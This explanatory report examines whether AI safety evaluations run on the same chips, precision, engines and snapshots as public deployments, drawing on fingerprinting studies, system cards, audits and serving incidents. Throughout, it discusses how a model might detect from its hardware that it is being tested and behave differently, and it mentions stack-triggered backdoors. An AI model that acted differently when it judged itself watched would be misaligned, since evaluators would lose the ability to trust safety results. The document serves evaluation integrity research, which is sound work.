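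The classifiers lost less accuracy when the batch size changed. Wimbauer and colleagues trained them on batches of 32, 64 and 128 requests and tested them on batches of 256, at temperature zero. The classifiers identified the GPU 97 percent of the time for Qwen2.5-7B, 85 percent for Llama-3.2 and 68 percent for Qwen3-4B. Wimbauer and colleagues call the drop marginal, which is fair for Qwen2.5-7B but not for Qwen3-4B. Still, all three figures are well above chance, so the output retains some information about the GPU when the batch size changes. This partly answers Zhang and colleagues' concern about batch size, although the two methods use different data.

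Wimbauer and colleagues doubt that their method would work on the largest commercial services. To collect examples, it needs a working copy of every candidate stack, which is not feasible for the private systems of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. They write that fingerprinting may be impossible without prior knowledge of the stack. They also expect numerical deviations to grow with the amount of computation, which would make larger models easier to fingerprint, but they did not test this.

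### What the classifier has that the model lacks

An outside tester can choose questions that have two answers so nearly tied that rounding decides between them. Few of the questions that users ask a deployed model will be like this. The tester can also ask the same question many times. With 113 prompts and 50 replies to each, one identification at a non-zero temperature takes 5,650 replies. Wimbauer and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off at 10 to 20 replies per prompt, which is still over 1,000 replies in total. In a single conversation, a model normally gives only one reply to each message.

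The tester also has examples of the model's replies, labelled by whether they came from an A100 or an H100. A model has no such examples unless its training supplied them, and it cannot collect them across conversations, so its own earlier output is a poor guide to its hardware.

But the model also has its activations, which contain far more information than its text. Comparing two experiments gives an idea of how much detail the text leaves out. Zhang and colleagues' classifier needed the scores from only four replies of about 13 words each, while Wimbauer and colleagues needed about 100 prompts to identify a GPU from text.

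The model cannot use those scores as the classifier does, however, because its later steps receive the chosen token and the cached results of earlier layers, but not the final scores. The classifier also reads the exact digits of each number, but the model's layers multiply thousands of numbers and round the results again. The classifier might therefore easily detect a pattern confined to the last digits that is almost impossible for the model to use.

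A consistent shift across many activations would be easier for the model to use, so we need experiments that look for such a shift and test whether the model uses it.

### Asking models about their own precision

The closest experiment concerns number formats rather than chips. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata, 2026) tested whether models can detect their own quantisation, the compression of their weights into fewer bits. The study used four open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, in their original 16-bit form and in 8-bit and 4-bit versions.

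First, the researchers asked the models questions such as "Are you quantized?" and "What is your weight bit-width?" in 240 variations, changing the order of the answer options so that a preference for the first option would not skew the results. The 8-bit models answered much like the 16-bit ones. Some 4-bit models answered differently. Qwen3-8B, for instance, said more often that it was quantised, but Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B hardly changed. The answers also varied so much between compression methods that Izawa and colleagues attribute the shifts to general damage and not to self-knowledge. Showing the models a sample of their own writing didn't help.

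Next, they tested whether the activations contained any information about which version of a model was running. They gave the three versions of each model the same prompts and trained a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, to tell them apart. Using the activations at the last token of a single prompt, the probe was right nearly 100 percent of the time after the first quantised layer and still more than 80 percent of the time in the final third of the layers. The information lay mainly in the direction of the activations, since a probe that used only their overall size was right about 60 percent of the time at best.

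The text of a reply contained almost no information about which version wrote it, although one prompt was enough to identify the version from its internals. When the researchers fed the replies of all three versions into the 16-bit model and trained a probe on the resulting activations, the probe identified the correct version just under 40 percent of the time, against 33 percent for guessing.

So these models had the information in a form that a later layer could use, but they did not report it. This is the best available evidence that a model can differ internally without its answers about itself reflecting the difference. However, Izawa and colleagues did not let the models reason before answering. They also asked only direct questions, which could miss a model that behaves differently at different precisions but cannot say which one it is running at.

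Izawa and colleagues then added one small set of trainable weights, shared by all three versions, and rewarded correct answers to questions about bit-width. Every version got the same questions, so only internal differences could reveal the answer. Accuracy passed 90 percent within 600 training steps and eventually reached 100 percent, including on phrasings not used in training.

But the models had learned to recognise only one compression method. When the researchers quantised the weights to 8 bits with two other methods, the models answered "16-bit" every time. Accuracy fell sharply even when they kept the method and changed only how many weights it compressed together. Training on two methods didn't solve the problem. If the effects of chips are similarly specific, a model trained to recognise one stack might fail to recognise the next version of it.

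It is unclear how far these results apply to chips. Quantisation changes the weights, so it shifts the activations in the same way each time the model sees a given prompt. Running the same weights on a different GPU changes only how sums are rounded. That effect is probably much smaller, and ordinary changes in batch size can partly hide it. The probe's near-perfect accuracy therefore likely overstates how easily a model's activations would reveal its chip. The self-reports are more informative about chips, because a model that cannot report a large, consistent disturbance seems unlikely to report a smaller, noisier one.

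Fornasiere and colleagues found that models can sometimes report disturbances to their activations, which seems to conflict with this. In one test, they showed a model a single sentence and asked the model whether it had been disturbed. Without any disturbance, no model said yes more than 12.6 percent of the time. With the strongest disturbances tested, most models said yes at least 66 percent of the time for dropout and 95.9 percent for added noise.

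One possible explanation is that these models could compare the disturbed activations with normal ones. Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed only the target sentence, so the rest of the prompt provided normal activations. Quantisation or a change of chip affects every token, so the model has no normal sample for comparison. Izawa and colleagues suggest that future work could train a model to remember its normal state so that it can notice departures from it. Neither study tested this explanation, and the disturbances also differed in kind and strength.

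### No direct test of hardware

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published experiment on whether an unmodified language model can detect which chip it is running on. *Inference-Engine Fingerprinting Attacks are Practical* (2026) treats a model identifying the software engine that serves it as a realistic threat, but engines were easier to identify than chips in Wimbauer and colleagues' tests. *FloatDoor* (2026), which uses small open models, concerns stack-dependent behaviour that people planted deliberately, as does *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*.

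A direct test could follow Izawa and colleagues' design but compare chips instead of compression methods. Researchers would run the same 16-bit weights on different chips, such as an H100, a TPU and a Trainium, and train a probe to identify the chip from the model's activations on a single prompt. They would then ask the model which chip it was using and check whether its behaviour on safety tests differed between chips. The probe would have to work at batch sizes and software versions that were not in its training data. Otherwise it might be detecting the settings of one session, and a high score would be weak evidence that it could identify the chip.

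## What developers and outside evaluators disclose about where tests run

To check whether safety tests run on the same machines as the public service, an outsider would need to know the chip, precision, inference engine, endpoint, and snapshot (the saved version of the weights) used for each.

Developers report their tests in system cards, such as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which has more than 190 pages. But developers mostly describe test conditions by specifying the model snapshot and the safeguards (the filters and classifiers placed around a model to block harmful requests or replies), and they say much less about the machines they ran the tests on.

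Developers may not name the chip they tested on because it seems unimportant, whether they ran the tests on production machines or on a research cluster. Leaving it out is therefore not evidence that the testing and deployment hardware differ.

### Snapshots and safeguards

Training produces many snapshots of a model, so a test result means little unless the reader knows which one the developer tested. In the Opus 5 card, published in July 2026, Anthropic states that every evaluation used the final snapshot, with safeguards, unless otherwise specified. One exception is the test of whether the model could run an online influence campaign, for which Anthropic also used a "helpful-only" version that has no safeguards and so does not refuse. For the most severe risks, Anthropic tests several snapshots during training and bases its decision on the release candidate and the trend across the earlier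 snapshots.

This default settles the snapshot, one of the five items, but leaves open which machines it ran on.

Anthropic also compared two ways of using the model. On claude.ai, its chat website, a system prompt (text that the provider puts ahead of the user's message) contains safety instructions. The API, the interface that other companies' software uses, was tested with no system prompt. The model handled harmful requests better under the claude.ai conditions. This comparison does not identify the endpoint, because the difference it describes is in the text given to the model, and Anthropic could have reproduced either condition on any machine by adding or removing the system prompt.

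OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes the safeguards and prompts used in its tests, but its sections on those tests name no chip, number format or inference engine. OpenAI ran its tests of harmful requests and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's training to refuse) without its production safeguards, to measure the model's own behaviour. Its deception tests left out a standard developer prompt that all OpenAI products include. Gray Swan, an outside company that tests resistance to attacks, worked with a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint", a snapshot of the model with safeguards on.

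OpenAI measured the effect of one difference between testing and deployment. It put models into simulated workplaces and counted unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases, with and without the written confirmation policy that users' agents get by default. The rate of these outcomes was 18.8 percent without the policy and 8.0 percent with it for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, and 3.4 and 3.0 percent for Astra. A similar comparison of two serving stacks would show directly whether the hardware affects a safety result.

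The Astra card also shows that a developer's figures can change after publication. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch, so two cards can give different scores for a model with the same name. On 22 September 2026, almost three weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, to correct "a misconfiguration in the previous evaluations". The correction notice does not identify the setting. The error may not have involved hardware, but it shows that a mistake in a test's set-up can affect published scores even when the model has not changed.

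### Benchmarks run through a public interface

Google discloses which API it used for some of its tests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* (2026) states that, unless otherwise noted, the company obtained its results through the Gemini API, using the model identifier gemini-3.5-flash and default sampling settings. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash* card attributed its scores to the AI Studio API, Google's interface for developers, and to a preview version whose identifier ends in 05-20.

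The practice is not uniform. The methodology paragraph in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* gives the sampling settings but no endpoint. The 3.5 Flash results also include exceptions. The Toolathlon team ran that benchmark itself, and some other scores come from public leaderboards. For SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, Google used an internal version of its Antigravity harness, the software that lets a model act as a coding agent. Customers may have had access to the same model, but not to that version of the harness.

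A test request sent to a public API probably goes through the same routing and runs on the same machines as a customer's request. This is an inference, since a company can reserve machines for its own traffic or put a new model on separate servers. When a developer tests through the API before release, the model has no public traffic yet, so batches may be smaller than they will be after release, and batch size alone changes the rounding.

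The larger limitation is that these benchmarks test capabilities, such as coding, reasoning and reading long documents. Google documents its safety tests elsewhere. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the card for an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, for its approach to evaluating content safety. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers the most severe risks, including weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The 3.5 Flash statement about the Gemini API therefore can't be assumed to apply to safety tests. A company might well run ordinary benchmarks through its public interface and keep questions about weapons on an internal system.

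Google does disclose its training setup in the 2.5 Flash model card, which lists TPUs as the hardware and JAX and ML Pathways as the software. It is hard to see why the chips used for testing would be more sensitive than those used for training.

The table compares these disclosures with those Trask, Messing and colleagues make about an outside test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model. A dash means the description of that test's set-up does not give the item.

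| Tests | Chip | Precision | Engine | Endpoint | Snapshot | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 (default for all evaluations) | – | – | – | – | Final | On |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (harmful requests and jailbreaks) | – | – | – | – | – | Off |
| Google, Gemini 3.5 Flash (capability benchmarks) | – | – | – | Gemini API | gemini-3.5-flash | – |
| Outside test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | NVIDIA H100 | – | – | Sealed cloud machine | – | – |

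### Tracing a test to the model that users get

Developers describe the snapshot better than any other item, but outsiders still have to take their word for it. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) tried to trace published safety tests to the models that customers use. They borrow the term "chain of custody" from law, where it means the record showing that the evidence in court is the evidence the police collected. They examined nine companies that serve their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and seven hosts, which run models on customers' behalf.

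For each of the nine companies, they took the latest safety document and looked for an identifier that a customer could use to call exactly the tested snapshot. They then looked for any way to confirm that a reply from the API came from that snapshot. The chain gets weaker at each step:

| What the company provides | Companies |
|---|---|
| Versioned model identifiers | 9 of 9 |
| Quantitative safety results | 7 of 9 |
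| A documented way to fix requests to one snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| A public list showing which snapshot each general name refers to | 2 of 9 |
| The callable identifier of the snapshot it tested | 1 of 9 |
| A way for outsiders to match a reply to the tested snapshot | 0 of 9 |

Anthropic is the only company that names the tested snapshot, and Abraham and Bucknall give it only partial credit. Anthropic states in its Claude Opus 4.7 card that it tested the final released snapshot, and each of its recent model identifiers refers to one fixed snapshot. But some of its dangerous-capability scores are the highest result from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards, so those scores do not describe the released model alone.

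More commonly, developers report results under a general model name without identifying the snapshot they tested. OpenAI's GPT-5 card reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. The card does not connect the two, so an auditor can't tell which snapshot produced the safety scores. General names can also hide changes to a model. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

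One person did the scoring in this study, but the co-author audited the evidence, and both searched for counterexamples whenever every company scored zero. The study covers only what companies make public, so a developer that scored zero may still keep exact internal records of which snapshot it tested and where.

Abraham and Bucknall's list of changes a provider can make after release includes new weights, lower precision, and different system prompts, filters and routing rules. It does not include moving the same weights to another chip or changing the kernel or inference engine. A company could therefore complete the chain of custody without disclosing its serving stack. Abraham and Bucknall also decided not to measure routing, because no provider in their sample reveals in its replies how it routed a request. Customers have no official way to find out which group of machines answered.

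*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports that none of 13 providers (seven developers and six hosts) fully met its standard for public documentation. The standard requires a provider to name the version it evaluated, show in its API which version is answering, and explain which changes in behaviour would lead it to repeat its tests or narrow its earlier safety claims.

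This is a demanding standard, since a provider could identify its snapshots perfectly and still fail because it has no policy on repeating tests. The count of zero is therefore less informative than Abraham and Bucknall's item-by-item results, which show which parts of the chain are missing. Two separate reviews found no complete chain, which makes it less likely that either overlooked one.

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* also reports four small probes of live services. One looked at replies that steer a user away from a harmful request without refusing it, which a simple count of refusals would miss. Another compared endpoints serving DeepSeek V3, a model whose weights anyone can download. A third compared languages within a single deployment, and the last followed a service for 30 days under deterministic settings. Behaviour varied with the type of response, the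 endpoint, the language and the date.

The DeepSeek probe is the closest of the four to a comparison of serving stacks, because the model has the same name on every endpoint. But the hosts may have used different precisions, system prompts, filters or even snapshots, and according to the paper, such variation can't be cleanly traced to one mechanism. In the 30-day probe, some drift is also to be expected even if the provider changes nothing, because a change in batch size can alter replies even at temperature zero, as the Feynman example showed.

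Contracts make independent checks harder still. Six of the nine companies Abraham and Bucknall examined have terms that restrict or might restrict benchmarking. Cohere's terms mention benchmarking explicitly. The other five, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, forbid using the service to build or support competing products, in language broad enough that it might cover benchmarking.

### How outside evaluators reach a model

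Anthropic ran most of the Opus 5 evaluations itself, but outside testers contributed some. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model's hacking abilities on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges and contributed to its alignment assessment. How much an outside evaluator can learn about the serving stack depends on how it accesses the model.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the two usual ways an evaluator can test a developer's model. The evaluator can send its questions through the developer's API, which lets the developer read them. If the questions then end up in training data, later models may score well because they have seen the test. Or the evaluator can obtain the weights and run the model itself, which exposes the developer's most valuable property to theft. Trask and colleagues write that some evaluators get direct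 access to weights for high-stakes work, such as examining a model's activations, but they know of no outside evaluator that has received an unprotected copy of a leading model's weights merely to keep a benchmark secret.

The two routes also differ in the machines they use. Evaluators who use the API probably reach the production stack, but they can't see what it consists of. With the weights, evaluators build a new stack and can specify every part of it, but it may not resemble anything the public uses.

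Google and several partners have tried a third approach, double-blind evaluation. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced in August 2026 that outside groups had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without seeing its weights or showing Google their questions. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit auditor, used unpublished questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. The Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own questions to try to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

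Both tests ran inside a secure enclave, a machine whose hardware encrypts everything in its memory so that even the cloud company that owns the machine can't read it. Trask and colleagues explain that the manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to sign a hash, a short code calculated from all the software it has loaded. Changing any of the software changes the hash. Each side checks the signature and confirms that the hash is the one it expects before the developer uploads its weights and inference code and the evaluator uploads its questions. The enclave then runs the test, releases the overall scores and shuts down.

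Each side can also hide parts of its own code from the other, but the enclave restricts the hidden parts to a list of approved operations, none of which can send data out. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a 2024 rehearsal where Anthropic and the UK institute used the same software with GPT-2, an old public model, and a public set of biology questions. According to Trask and colleagues, the rehearsal used five rows of that set.

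The enclave pilot is unusual in that its chip is public. The tests used NVIDIA H100s on Google Cloud, in the single-GPU machine type a3-highgpu-1g. The evaluators could also verify the software against its hash, so they had better evidence of what ran during the test than API users normally have. But the signature covers only the test machine, and an outsider couldn't check whether the public version of Flash Lite ran the same way.

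There is some reason to think that public requests to Flash Lite did not run on GPUs. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs and serves at least some models on them. The security company NCC Group (2025) audited Private AI Compute, a Google cloud system used by phone apps, and the audit covered both the part that serves models and a hardened TPU platform. However, NVIDIA has announced that Google is making Gemini available on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs for companies that want to run it on their own premises, so not every Gemini deployment is limited to TPUs. This evidence does not establish which chips handled the public Flash Lite requests.

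Suppose that Google served Flash Lite to the public only on TPUs. The test and public stacks would then not overlap, and the total variation distance between them would be 1, the maximum. Any model able to recognise an H100 could tell that it was not in ordinary public service. This is the worst case, and the pilot gave no evidence that Flash Lite recognised its hardware or acted on it. The pilot does show that hiding test questions from the developer can conflict with matching deployment. The developer can see questions sent through its public API, while an enclave hides them by moving the test to a machine that ordinary users never reach. A developer could avoid the conflict by serving some public traffic from identical enclaves. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at under 5 percent, although the cost of using a different chip could be much larger.

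### Models that anyone can download

Trask and colleagues note that evaluators can download an open-weight model and run the tests on machines they control. Evaluators can also publish the chip, precision, inference engine and model snapshot they used without asking anyone's permission.

An open-weight model has no single deployment for a test to match. The developer may offer its own service, several hosts may run the same weights on different chips, and other users may run them on their own computers. A test on the evaluator's machines can reproduce one of these setups but can't represent all of them.

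Abraham and Bucknall found that hosts publish little about how they run these models. Of the seven hosts, only Together AI disclosed the precision it used for each model. It served gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in MXFP4, a 4-bit format. Groq served the same weights without disclosing the precision. An evaluator could therefore test in Together AI's number format but would have to guess Groq's. Precision is useful to know because number format came first in Cankaya's ranking.

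Replicate, another host, solves the snapshot problem by labeling each deployment with a hash of its contents and keeping old versions available. An evaluator who records the hash can later confirm that the host is serving an identical copy. Abraham and Bucknall take these two examples as proof that disclosure is feasible and that companies that don't disclose are choosing not to. That seems right for hosts of open models, whose weights are public anyway. It is less clear for a company with secret weights and a mixed fleet, which might not want competitors to know how cheaply it runs its models. Such a company could still disclose whether its tests and its public service used the same hardware and software, without describing either.

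### What reporting standards ask for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, addresses part of this problem. Under the standard, developers should state which tested version was identical to the deployed model, or that none was. If they tested other versions, they should state which had all the deployment safeguards. If they did not test the deployed version, they should estimate how its capabilities differ from those of a version they did test.

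Anthropic's default statement for Opus 5 nearly meets the first of these requirements. But that requirement applies to versions of the model and does not mention chips, number formats or inference engines. A developer could therefore test the final weights on a research cluster, serve them from quite different machines, and truthfully report that the two models were identical.

European law is vaguer on this point. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, and the accompanying code of practice adds commitments on monitoring and on reporting updates. Abraham and Bucknall point out that such frameworks often attach duties to a "material" or "substantial" change without saying what counts as one. The European Commission's guidelines include a rough threshold based on the computing power used to modify a model, but it applies mainly to further training. Moving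 a model to new chips involves no training, so the threshold would not cover it.

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing these terms with three triggers. A developer would have to repeat its safety tests after a large change in dangerous capabilities or refusals. It would have to update its documentation after a measurable drift in replies to a large fixed set of prompts. It would also have to publicly disclose any change to certain components, such as system prompts, filters or routing rules, within a set period. A change of chip would not necessarily trigger disclosure, because hardware is not among the listed components. It could trigger new safety tests or a documentation update, but only if it changed the model's replies enough to cross the threshold.

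## What incidents and audits show about production systems

Developers rarely say which machines they run safety tests on, but they sometimes describe the machines behind their public services after something goes wrong. Outsiders have also measured how those services behave. These accounts and measurements are the best public evidence of what deployed models run on.

### Three faults in Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives the most detailed account. It covers August and early September 2025, when users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic ran Claude on AWS Trainium, NVIDIA GPUs and Google TPUs, and offered it through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. It held all these deployments to "strict equivalence standards" so that users would get answers of the same quality whichever chip handled their request. Two platforms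 could meet that aim and still differ in the last digits of every activation.

Anthropic traced the complaints to three faults that overlapped in time:

| Fault | Where it occurred | Models | Began (2025) | Ended (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests sent to long-context servers | Claude API, Bedrock and, very rarely, Vertex AI | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | 4 to 18 September, as the fix spread |
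| Corrupted tokens | Claude API, on TPUs | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 28 August (Opus), 2 September (Sonnet) |
| Most probable token dropped | Claude API, on TPUs | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both) | 4 September (Haiku), 12 September (Opus 3) |

The first fault was a routing error that sent some ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to servers Anthropic had configured for an upcoming version of the model, which could take in a million tokens at once. The error initially affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, made it more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 percent. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted. The share of requests misrouted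 peaked at 0.18 percent on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Vertex AI.

Anthropic doesn't explain why servers configured for long texts gave worse answers to short ones, so it is unclear which part of the serving stack caused the problem.

The second fault came from a wrong setting on the TPU servers behind Anthropic's own API. A feature meant to speed up generation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A reply to an English question might contain a Thai greeting, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, quoted Anthropic's first notice about Opus 4.1, in which the company attributed the problem to "a rollout of our inference stack" and said the problem lasted 56.5 hours.

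### How the most probable token disappeared

The third fault began with a difference in numerical precision, which usually affects only the last digits of a result. The software that picks Claude's next token excludes very unlikely ones with a method called top-p sampling. It ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the top ones until their probabilities add up to a threshold (typically 0.99 or 0.999), and picks one of those at random. Anthropic splits each model across tens of chips or more, so the chips have to exchange data to produce the ranking.

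Claude's code computed these probabilities in bfloat16. But the part of a TPU that handles such operations works natively in 32 bits, so XLA, the compiler that translates the code into TPU instructions, can save time by converting some operations to 32 bits. The setting that allows this is on by default. As a result, two operations that should have agreed on the most probable token ran at different precisions and sometimes disagreed.

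A simplified example, not taken from Anthropic's code, shows how a token could be dropped this way. Suppose the most probable token has a probability of 0.4002. One operation finds the highest probability in bfloat16, where numbers of that size are about 0.002 apart, so it rounds 0.4002 to roughly 0.4004. Another operation works in 32 bits and keeps only tokens with at least that probability. It discards the top token because 0.4002 is less than 0.4004.

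In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU code sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, and added a workaround. In August 2025, its engineers found the precision mismatch and rewrote the sampling code to fix it. They removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer needed, and its removal exposed a second bug.

To save time, the code found the most probable tokens with a shortcut called approximate top-k. The shortcut is supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable candidates, where they hardly matter. However, a compiler bug made it return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations, sometimes leaving out the most probable token. The December workaround had accidentally been hiding this bug.

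The bug also appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5 and found complaints about Opus 3 that were consistent with it, but could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4. The company rolled back the change for all three models, then switched to an exact top-k method and moved some other operations to 32-bit precision, accepting a minor loss of efficiency.

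Batch size changes with load, so a bug like this could appear in deployment but not in a lightly loaded test on the same chip and software.

### Why the tests missed the faults

Before a change reaches all users, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance checks, and tries the change on a small group. These checks did not catch the faults. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, such as a stray token. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to have no common cause. Anthropic also concluded that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations.

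Sampling noise can easily hide such a fault. Suppose an evaluator sends 1,000 questions to the production service, and the model normally answers 80 percent correctly. The score would have a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. If the model were ten points less accurate on the wrong servers, sending 0.8 percent of requests there would lower the score by 0.08 points. Sending 16 percent there, as happened in the worst hour, would lower it by 1.6 points. The evaluator would almost certainly miss the first drop and could easily miss the second.

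Safety evaluations were among the checks that failed to reveal the faults. Anthropic doesn't report separate safety scores for the faulty servers, so there is no way to tell whether the faults barely affected safety or the tests were too coarse to show an effect.

Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and added a check for unexpected characters before each deployment. It also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on "true production systems". This implies that it had not been doing so before, at least not continuously, but it doesn't show where Anthropic ran the safety tests reported in its system cards.

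### Deployment as a changing mixture

These incidents make it hard to treat "the deployment hardware" as a single thing. Which stacks handle a customer's requests, and how often, depends on the service and the date. An outside evaluator who tested Sonnet 4 through Bedrock in the last week of August 2025 would have been using a real production endpoint, but no number of runs could have revealed the corrupted tokens, because neither TPU fault occurred on Bedrock. At most 0.18 percent of Bedrock requests went to the wrong servers, while customers of Anthropic's own API were exposed to the corrupted tokens and far more of the misrouting. This is a real instance of the coverage problem in the fleet example, where tests never reach one of the platforms.

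Matching the type of chip may not be enough either. The two TPU faults affected only the TPU servers behind Anthropic's own API. Anthropic doesn't state which chips serve its customers on Vertex AI, but if some are TPUs, the faults depended on software settings as well as the chip, and an evaluator who matched only the chip could have missed them.

Anthropic's routing is "sticky": once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. The earlier fleet example assumed that the router picks a chip independently for each request, which gave a total variation distance of 0.97 after five requests. If a conversation stays on one server, the distance remains at 0.5. But the model then runs on the same stack throughout, so it has more chances to detect a consistent pattern. Sticky routing also reduces the effective sample size of some tests, since 1,000 messages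 in 100 conversations may sample the fleet only about 100 times.

The incidents show that stacks can differ by much more than rounding, which is only the first of the four conditions for stack-dependent behaviour. They don't show a model responding to its hardware. A model with no representation of testing or deployment would have produced the same errors. In the third fault, for instance, the model could compute sensible probabilities and the software around it would still discard the best token.

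However, a corrupted token becomes part of the text that the model uses to generate the next token. The model could in principle infer from a Thai greeting in an English reply, for example, that it was running on a faulty server. It would still need a reason to associate faulty servers with deployment, and both TPU faults lasted less than three weeks.

### Comparing chips at OpenAI

OpenAI has published a more direct comparison of hardware. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes an investigation into complaints that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had got worse around the launch of GPT-5-Codex in September 2025. The Codex team ran evaluations on each type of hardware in its fleet and noticed "slight performance issues" on some older machines. It also trained statistical models to predict whether users kept using Codex from one hour to the next, based on features such as hardware,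 software version, time of day and subscription type. The results gave some support to the finding about older hardware, which the team then took out of service.

This is the clearest public case of a developer finding that its own model performed differently on different machines in production, but the evidence is limited. Tibo doesn't name the hardware, give the size of the effect or explain its cause. Older machines may need different kernels, which could have caused the difference instead of the chip itself. The evaluations apparently measured how well Codex worked, and Tibo mentions no comparison of refusals or deception across chips.

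The investigation found other small differences but no single large cause for the complaints. One difference was a bug in constrained sampling, which restricts the tokens a model may choose so that its output fits a required format. The bug produced token sequences that were unusual for the model, and Codex sometimes switched languages mid-sentence. OpenAI believes this affected fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions.

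Another was a change in how the API prepared requests, which had added two newlines around the description of the model's tools. The team concluded that these did not affect performance. But if testing and deployment used different versions of the API, the newlines would be part of the model's input and could distinguish the two far more clearly than a different chip would.

Some OpenAI staff had been using a different setup from the public. At the start of the investigation, the company moved all internal use to the public setup. It also removed more than 60 feature flags, which turn a piece of code on or off for some requests, and was removing 80 more. Each flag can add another variant of the service, so two requests could go through different software even on identical chips.

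### Incidents in 2026

The public record of serving faults in 2026 is less detailed. In January, a configuration mismatch between inference servers caused the load balancer to overload some of them, according to Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026). Users had about two hours of errors and degraded service across two incidents. Anthropic doesn't report that the model's answers changed. The mismatch shows only that servers for the same model can unintentionally have different configurations.

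A fault at Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, is more relevant to behaviour, although the evidence is second-hand. *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, a news summary of the company's technical post, says that people who used GLM-5 models for complex coding tasks reported garbled text, repetition and rare characters. The company was handling hundreds of millions of such calls a day. Its engineers could not reproduce the problem in standard inference environments and took weeks to find the causes. If the summary is accurate, a test on a lightly loaded copy of the system would not have revealed the fault.

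Complaints like these can also have causes outside the serving stack. In April 2026, Anthropic explained another wave of complaints about Claude in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* and confirmed that its API and inference layer were unaffected. One cause was a lower default for how long the model reasons. Another was a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The third was a system prompt instruction to be brief, which lowered the score on one evaluation by 3 percent.

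Users' complaints were intermittent and fit no single pattern, much like those about the previous summer's faults. Someone who sees only the replies can't easily tell a compiler bug from an edited prompt. Anthropic's own evaluations and internal use did not reproduce the April problems at first either, partly because an experiment that ran only on its internal servers interfered. Anthropic decided, as OpenAI had, to have more of its staff use exactly the version that the public gets.

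### What outsiders can measure

Open-weight models can run on an even wider mix of stacks, because each host chooses its own machines. SGLang's *GLM-5.1* guide covers four NVIDIA and three AMD chips for this one model and offers a choice of number formats. The guide doesn't show which of these options hosts actually use.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested how much a model's score depends on the company hosting it. It ran several open models, including gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.6, on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, and changed only the host. Every model's score differed between hosts, and the choice of host hurt the scores of newer models more than those of established ones. Epoch concludes that the host is the largest source of variation when an evaluator accesses a model, especially an open one.

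However, most of the causes Epoch identified have little to do with arithmetic. Some hosts rejected requests because too many had arrived, and others returned replies that were empty or cut off. Amazon Bedrock did not receive the correct reasoning setting from OpenRouter, which relayed the requests, so gpt-oss-120b performed the same at all three reasoning levels. Epoch lists hardware and inference engines among the possible causes but did not isolate the effect of either. It says that splitting a model across GPUs in different ways has a measurable but small effect.

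The test used too few questions to detect a small hardware effect. When Epoch varied only the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74 to 80 percent, a difference that chance could explain with so few questions.

Epoch also counted requests that kept failing as wrong answers, which it does not usually do for published scores. This lowers an unreliable host's score, but in a safety test, scoring failed requests could make the host's model look safer, because an evaluator who counts only harmful replies would treat an empty or cut-off reply as safe.

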